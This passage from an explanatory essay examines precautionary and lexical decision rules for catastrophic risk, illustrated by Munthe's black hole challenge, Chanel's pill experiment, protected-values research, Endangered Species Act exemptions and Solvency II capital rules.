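Steel and Bartha also distinguish catastrophes that can happen more than once from "terminal" ones, after which nothing else makes any difference. Suppose one plan has a 1% chance of causing two catastrophes together, and another has a 1.5% chance of causing one. If the catastrophes are not terminal, the rule compares the expected number, 0.02 for the first plan and 0.015 for the second, so the second plan is better. If they are terminal, only the chance of at least one matters, so the first plan is better.

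A serious problem with this reply is that ordinary gains and losses count only when two options have exactly the same total risk, which will almost never happen if probabilities can take any value. The country would have to build the reactors even if they lowered the risk by only 1 in a trillion and cost half its national income, unless that loss of income itself made a catastrophe more likely. Stefánsson notes that if the catastrophe is human extinction, the rule is the same as Nick Bostrom's "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome.

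### The black hole challenge

A government that followed the lexical rule would keep spending on safety as long as another dollar lowered the risk of catastrophe at all. Unlike the planner in Martin and Pindyck's model, it could not leave some catastrophes unaverted on the grounds of high cost. It would fund schools and hospitals only if they reduced the risk as effectively as any other spending, or if nothing could reduce it further.

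In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), Steel and Bartha explain how their lexical model can still recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. One such case is when safety spending stops reducing the risk beyond some point. If the first $30 billion halves the risk and further spending has no effect, all budgets of $30 billion or more are equally safe, so the government should spend exactly $30 billion on safety and use the rest for other purposes. But if the next billion would lower the risk by even 1 in a trillion, the government must spend that too.

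Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that the problem extends to any view that gives special urgency to existential risks. Decision-makers always lack some relevant information and can always delay a decision to learn more. For ordinary risks, institutions decide when to stop gathering evidence, for example by setting how much a new medicine needs for approval. When the possible harm is the end of humanity, no amount of research seems excessive, so research on any one such risk could use up all the available time and money.

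Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that religions give conflicting instructions, and that existential risks have better evidence behind them. Munthe answers that people can imagine just as many conflicting ways for humanity to end, and that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary. The second answer overlooks that people can weigh risks by their probability, giving less likely threats less attention without setting a minimum standard. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from surveys of the sky.

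#### Two ways to stop

Munthe first proposes identifying an option that is "good enough". Suppose regulators have ten options for a new crop, from using it immediately to never using it, with increasing amounts of research in between. If the sixth option is good enough, it becomes much harder to justify either the risks of doing less research or the costs of doing more.

Munthe prefers an absolute standard for what makes an option good enough, but does not supply one. He prefers it because a compromise between the extremes on offer may not match what is good enough. If people already lived for 300 years and a risky treatment might extend that to 400 or 500, every outcome would be more than good enough, whereas a choice between lifespans of 30, 40 and 50 years might contain nothing good enough. And if the survival of humanity is one of the things being weighed, a compromise would still favour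 spending almost everything on it.

The second proposal is to set end points and exit points before the work begins. Munthe argues that people are reluctant to start a project that might consume everything they have, and that once they have started one, they tend to find reasons to continue. Without limits fixed in advance, they may ignore existential risks and spend too much on lesser ones. The limits can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. Munthe finds this proposal slightly more promising than the first.

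It is easier to apply, but it explains why there should be a limit without showing where the limit is. Under the lexical rule, a government that reached its exit point but could easily continue would have to continue. To explain why it may stop, Munthe needs something like the first proposal, which already implies that some reductions in risk are not worth their cost.

A finite price on extinction directly gives a point at which to stop spending, if each further dollar buys less safety than the last. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, each $1 billion spent on prevention halves the remaining risk, and extinction counts as a loss of $10,000 trillion. The first billion avoids an expected loss of $5 trillion. The thirteenth avoids about $1.2 billion, but the fourteenth avoids about $0.6 billion, less than it costs, so the government should stop after thirteen. If extinction were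 ten times as bad, it should stop after sixteen. Munthe's challenge is therefore much less serious for a finite price than for lexical priority, although a finite price could still justify enormous spending if the cost of further safety rose slowly.

### When people cannot compare the risks

An agency can choose the lowest total risk only if it can compare the risks. Defenders of precaution often say their principle is most useful when this is impossible, either because nobody can give reliable probabilities (deep uncertainty) or because two values have no common measure (incommensurability). Peterson's proofs that precautionary rules are incoherent assumed that people can compare everything, so they seemed not to cover these cases.

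Stewart removes that assumption by asking only which options are acceptable, without ranking them all from best to worst. Someone torn between patriotism and pacifism may regard both enlisting and refusing to enlist as acceptable without thinking them equally good. Stewart then shows that two conditions conflict:

- Precaution: suppose two options each carry a risk of catastrophe that is too large to ignore, and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. If one option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable.
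- Trade-offs: there is at least one pair of options like this in which the more dangerous one is acceptable.

The second condition is weaker than the trade-off conditions Peterson and Stefánsson used. It requires only a single pair of options, and the more dangerous one doesn't have to be better than the safer one, or even comparable with it. This makes the proof a good reply to anyone who hopes incommensurability will allow both precaution and occasional exceptions. But the second condition comes close to denying the first, so the proof gives no reason to accept the second. A strict defender of precaution can reject the second condition, as Boyer-Kassem seemed willing to do with Peterson's version.

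Stewart also describes a rule that considers trade-offs first and precaution second, the reverse of Bartha and DesRoches's order. It uses a range of probabilities where no single estimate is justified. The agency first keeps only the options that have the highest expected utility on at least one estimate in the range. It then picks the one whose lowest expected utility across the range is highest.

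Suppose B's risk in the earlier example could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, with L at 1 million. Option A is then worth 99, B between −850 and 140, and C −0.9. In the first step, the agency discards C because it is never the best option. It keeps both A and B, since B is best at the lowest estimate of its risk and A is best at the highest. The agency then chooses A because B might be worth as little as −850, whereas under the lexical rule it would have chosen C.

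Under Stewart's order, the agency uses caution to choose between options when the evidence doesn't settle which is better, but a tiny difference in risk doesn't override every gain. The order achieves this by giving up catastrophe's exemption from trade-offs, since the agency must assign L a finite value before it can take the first step. If the agency learned B's exact risk, the rule would become ordinary expected utility maximization.

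## Do people and regulators refuse to trade against catastrophe?

Stewart's rule requires a finite value for catastrophe, but many people seem to place no finite value on their own deaths. In February 1998 the economist Olivier Chanel emailed colleagues at a French research centre for quantitative economics, asking them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. He asked whether they would swallow one if they would receive a million French francs for surviving. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) reports that 33 of the 64 who answered refused. In 2009 Chanel put the question to 57 of the same people and 63 newer colleagues, and 77 of the 120 refused.

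### The pill experiment

Chanel and Chichilnisky put the prize at $220,000, although a million francs was worth about $169,500 at the 1998 exchange rate they give. If the refusers were weighing expected losses, and valued every dollar equally, they must have thought that a 1 in a billion chance of death cost more than the prize. The value L that they placed on their own lives then satisfies

L > $220,000 ÷ 0.000000001 = $220 trillion

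which is about seven times the annual output of the world economy at the time. Economists usually arrive at figures between $1.7 million and $7 million. They often infer them from wages: if lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of death, they apparently value a life at $1 million. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) rejects this method, citing the economist Peter Dorman's work against the idea that workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. But the usual estimates would have to be too low by a factor of about 30 million to match the refusers' figure.

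People take much larger risks every day. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles, so a 1 in a billion chance of death corresponds to less than 150 yards of driving. Someone who drives ten miles to save $20 takes about 120 times the risk of the pill and, by the same arithmetic, values life at less than $170 million. No single finite value of life is consistent with both taking that drive and refusing the pill. One subject who switched from no to yes in 2009 explained that everyday life involved much bigger risks for smaller rewards.

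Some refusals were conditional. Three people said the sum wasn't big enough, and another would have accepted if close to absolute poverty. Family mattered too. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 12 switched from yes to no and 3 from no to yes, and 9 of these 15 had had children in between. One, now married with twins, wanted nothing more. $220,000 may not be worth much to someone like that.

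*Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) tests whether ordinary risk aversion could explain the refusals. If each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last, they can refuse the pill while valuing life at only a few million dollars. The paper finds a utility function under which a person would do this and still value a coin toss between $100 and $200 at almost exactly its average, $150. The function is less sensible for larger sums, because the same person would refuse a coin toss that might lose them $70,000, however much they might win.

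The subjects may also have misjudged the probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky doubt that they misunderstood it, since 84% had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics. They suggest that those who refused focused on the frightening outcome and ignored how unlikely it was, which Sunstein calls "probability neglect". The wording may have had an effect too, because people usually ask for more money to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it. Slides from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, cite a 2014 review by Tunçel and Hammitt in which the first amount averaged about five times the second for health and safety, a ratio far too small to explain the gap on its own.

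Of these explanations, only probability neglect covers the subjects who, according to Blasco and Chichilnisky, would refuse however large the pile. Expected utility with finite values can't explain their refusal, because a large enough pile always makes the pill worth taking. Blasco and Chichilnisky instead use Chichilnisky's ranking, which gives the worst case a fixed share of the weight. If life is worth $3 million, anyone who gives the worst case more than about 7% of the weight will refuse at any probability.

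This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the weight can vary from person to person, so the theory is consistent with either accepting or refusing the pill, and the experiment hardly tests it. Second, the calculation treats refusal as safe, but someone who refuses the pill might still die that day, so death is the worst case either way. The extra term then no longer counts against the pill, and the rule recommends swallowing it.

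Chanel and Chichilnisky present their theory as an alternative account of rational behaviour, partly because it fits the answers better. But people's refusal to make a trade does not show that refusing is rational. The ECHA slides use the question of which is larger, 5 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, to illustrate the trouble people have with small probabilities. The second is larger, and would be even if most people chose the first. Likewise, the fact that 31 people accepted in 1998 does not show that accepting was rational.

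### Protected values

Some people refuse to trade away forests, species or human lives, including their own. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for absolute values that people resist trading against other values, particularly economic ones. They suggested that these values express rules about actions rather than consequences.

Protected values differ from lexical priority for avoiding a catastrophe. Someone who gave forests lexical priority would cut down one forest if that saved two. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports that people with protected values are less willing than others to do so. Many also say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would change nothing.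 *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found instead that protected values went with a duty to act more often than with a ban on acting. Neither pattern amounts to minimising the probability of a bad outcome.

Baron and Leshner tested how firm the refusals were. They read 13 situations to 50 students, who said whether each was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. On average 57% said so, and the share ranged from 28% for eating tuna from boats that kill dolphins to 90% for a company that dumps its rubbish in a river. The interviewer then asked the students to think of a benefit that would make the action acceptable.

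| Situation | Said "never acceptable" | Of those, could think of a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Building a dam that threatens fish with extinction | 36% | 72% |
| Cutting down an old-growth forest | 58% | 69% |
| Exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals | 80% | 46% |
| Laying water pipes that contain lead | 88% | 39% |

Across all the situations, students could think of a counterexample to about half of their refusals, but they withdrew only about a tenth of them. In a second experiment, 50 people recruited online could choose among several reasons for an exception. They accepted economic benefits as a reason in 11% of cases and saving a human life in 30%. In 38% of cases, they could not imagine any situation that would make the action acceptable.

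In later experiments in the same paper, people expressed protected values less often when the harm was smaller or less likely, even though they claimed that the amount made no difference. Baron and Leshner infer that people who call a value absolute have in mind a violation of a certain size and likelihood. This is evidence that such answers don't express support for zero tolerance of risk.

Evidence on how people respond to larger amounts is more mixed. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* reports that offering more money relieved guilt less among people with protected values than among others. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of asking about trade-offs, and only one reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values attend less to quantities.

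People may also refuse a trade because others would condemn them for considering it. In an experiment that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a sick boy and keeping $1 million for the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for deliberating. Answers to a questionnaire may therefore partly reflect which trades people are willing to be seen considering.

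People break their stated refusals in daily life, but that isn't enough reason to dismiss the refusals. Baron and Leshner point out that someone who discovers such a lapse may regret the action and keep the value. They also explain why a government can't simply add these values to a cost-benefit analysis. If one survey respondent gives a forest an infinite value, the average is infinite whatever everyone else answers. If another gives an infinite value to something that conflicts with the forest, the survey can't support any decision.

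### The Endangered Species Act

For a time, American law seemed to forbid trading a species' survival for any other benefit. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to the Tellico Dam, which was almost finished and had cost more than $100 million. The dam threatened the snail darter, a fish about three inches long. The court stopped the project by six votes to three, holding that Congress had meant to "halt and reverse the trend toward species extinction, whatever the cost".

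Congress amended the Act within months, creating an Endangered Species Committee that can exempt a project even if it may wipe out a species. The committee, nicknamed the "God Squad", consists of six senior federal officials and one person from each affected state. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), to exempt a project the members must find that it has no reasonable and prudent alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, that it matters regionally or nationally, and that the applicant has followed the rules in good faith.

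The usual way to get an exemption is therefore to pass a cost-benefit test. Granting one implies that the project's advantage is worth more than the added risk to the species, and a refusal can imply the opposite. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico dam in 1979, but its members judged that the dam's benefits did not justify even the cost of finishing it, so they did not need to put a value on the fish. Congress then exempted the dam in a spending bill. The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

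The committee granted exemptions only in 1979, for a dam in Wyoming, and in 1992, for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl. The government withdrew the second exemption after a lawsuit. The Act rarely forces a choice between a project and a species, because agencies can usually change the project enough to protect the species. NRDC, an environmental group, says the required consultations very rarely stop a project entirely. Protecting a species therefore usually means paying for changes to a project, not giving it up.

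On March 31, 2026 the committee granted its third exemption, for oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico. It covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to The Lens' *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ blocks endangered-species protections in the Gulf of Mexico*. The species most at risk is the Rice's whale. The government estimated in 2022 that 51 remained, and federal scientists found in 2025 that drilling could jeopardise the species' survival without precautions such as measures to keep ships from hitting whales.

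This time the committee used a different clause of the Act, under which it "shall" grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that environmental lawsuits threatened to halt production in the Gulf, which would weaken the armed forces and benefit Iran and Russia. Earthjustice, which represents groups suing over the decision, replies that production is at record levels with the protections in place.

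The security clause doesn't require comparing costs and benefits, so an exemption under it doesn't imply a particular price for a species. The clause works more like a second lexical priority, ranking national security above the survival of the species and survival above ordinary gains. Hegseth's argument was also precautionary in form, since it relied on what a court might do in future.

Opponents dispute whether the clause lets the committee skip its usual procedure. NRDC (2026) argues in its complaint that the exemption is unlawful because the committee held no formal hearing and made none of the usual findings. In a similar suit, the Justice Department argued that only appeals courts may review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026). The exemption has already affected other litigation. In June a federal judge dismissed a challenge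 to the 2025 scientific analysis as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’ ruling*, 2026).

### The safe minimum standard

Conservation economists developed a rule that also allows an exception. In 1952 Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup argued for a safe minimum standard, under which society keeps enough of a living resource to avoid an irreversible decline. In 1978 Richard Bishop applied the standard to endangered species, arguing that society should preserve a species unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large.

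The standard exempts a species' survival from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but only up to that cost. It doesn't specify who may lift the exemption, so in practice whoever controls the budget, usually a legislature, decides. Supporters can reply that the limit comes from public deliberation, and that the standard puts the burden of proof on those who would let the species die out.

A fixed limit still implies a price, which varies from case to case. Suppose a government will spend up to $1 billion to save any one species. If the money would lower the chance of extinction from 50% to zero, the government is willing to pay up to $2 billion per extinction avoided. If it would lower the chance from 2% to 1%, the figure is $100 billion. To keep the price consistent, the government would have to set the limit in proportion to the reduction in risk, as cost-benefit analysis does.

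Bishop first defended the standard with a version of maximin, but in 1991 he and Richard Ready showed that whether maximin supports the standard depends on what is uncertain. Suppose a project worth 10 would destroy a plant, and a disease would cause a loss of 100 unless the plant provides a cure.

- If the plant certainly contains the cure but the disease may never arrive, the worst result of preserving the plant is 0, because society goes without the project but can cure the disease. The worst result of building is a net loss of 90, so maximin favours preservation.
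- If the disease is certain but the plant may be useless, the worst result of preservation is a loss of 100, because society suffers the disease and has no gain from the project to set against it. The worst result of building is again a net loss of 90, so maximin favours building.

Most rare species are closer to the second case, since nobody knows their uses. The proviso needs a basis other than maximin, such as a judgement that extinction is very bad but that preventing it can cost too much.

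### Solvency II

Insurance regulators set a numerical limit on the probability of ruin. Under Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers since 2016, a company must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with a probability of 99.5%. This is a chance constraint with a limit of 1 in 200. A company that stays within the limit is free to pursue profit.

The regulators accept some risk of failure. If an insurer stayed exactly at the limit and its risks were independent from year to year, it would have about a 5% chance of exhausting its capital within ten years and 22% within fifty. Under the rule, a shortfall of €1 million also counts the same as one of €1 billion. Switzerland's equivalent test is more sensitive to extreme losses because it uses the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

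Supervisors can relax the requirement for a time. An insurer that falls below it must submit a recovery plan within two months and restore its capital within six. The supervisor may add three months, or up to seven years if an exceptional shock has hit much of the industry. The longer extension makes sense because forcing every insurer to sell assets during a crash could make the crash worse, but it also makes the rule most flexible when many insurers are in danger together. Supervisors have less flexibility when an insurer falls below a second, lower capital requirement, because it loses its licence if it can't recover within three months.

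The 99.5% requirement implies a finite price for an insurer's failure. Suppose a company's annual result is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of €100 million, and each extra €1 million of capital costs €60,000 a year. The company needs about €258 million of capital to meet the requirement. Another €1 million would lower its chance of failure by about 1.4 in 10,000, so the requirement's shadow price is about €415 million per failure avoided. If regulators allowed only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, the price would rise to about €1.8 billion. If the standard deviation were twice as large, both prices would double.
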